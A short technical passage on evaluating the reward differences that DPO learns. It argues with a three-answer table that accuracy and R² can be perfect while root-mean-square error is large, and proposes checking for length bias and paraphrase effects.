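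The results should include the root-mean-square error in the reward differences alongside accuracy and R², because a model can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. The next table uses the three-answer example, where the true differences are 0.667 between A and B, 0.333 between B and C, and 1 between A and C.

| Learned differences (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Correct signs | R² of rewards | Root-mean-square error |
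|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.167, 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 2.667, 1.333, 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 0.333, 0.667, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

The last row has the lowest R² and the smallest error. Before training, all implicit differences are zero and the root-mean-square error is 0.72. The error in the second row is three times worse than that, even though its accuracy and correlation are perfect.

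If the true rewards were known, regressing the error in DPO's reward differences on the difference in length would also show whether DPO overrates long answers or whether the reward model scores them higher too. In the agreement experiment, the same answers always won. The same calculation on paraphrases would show whether the reversed signs found there also occur when the labels vary.
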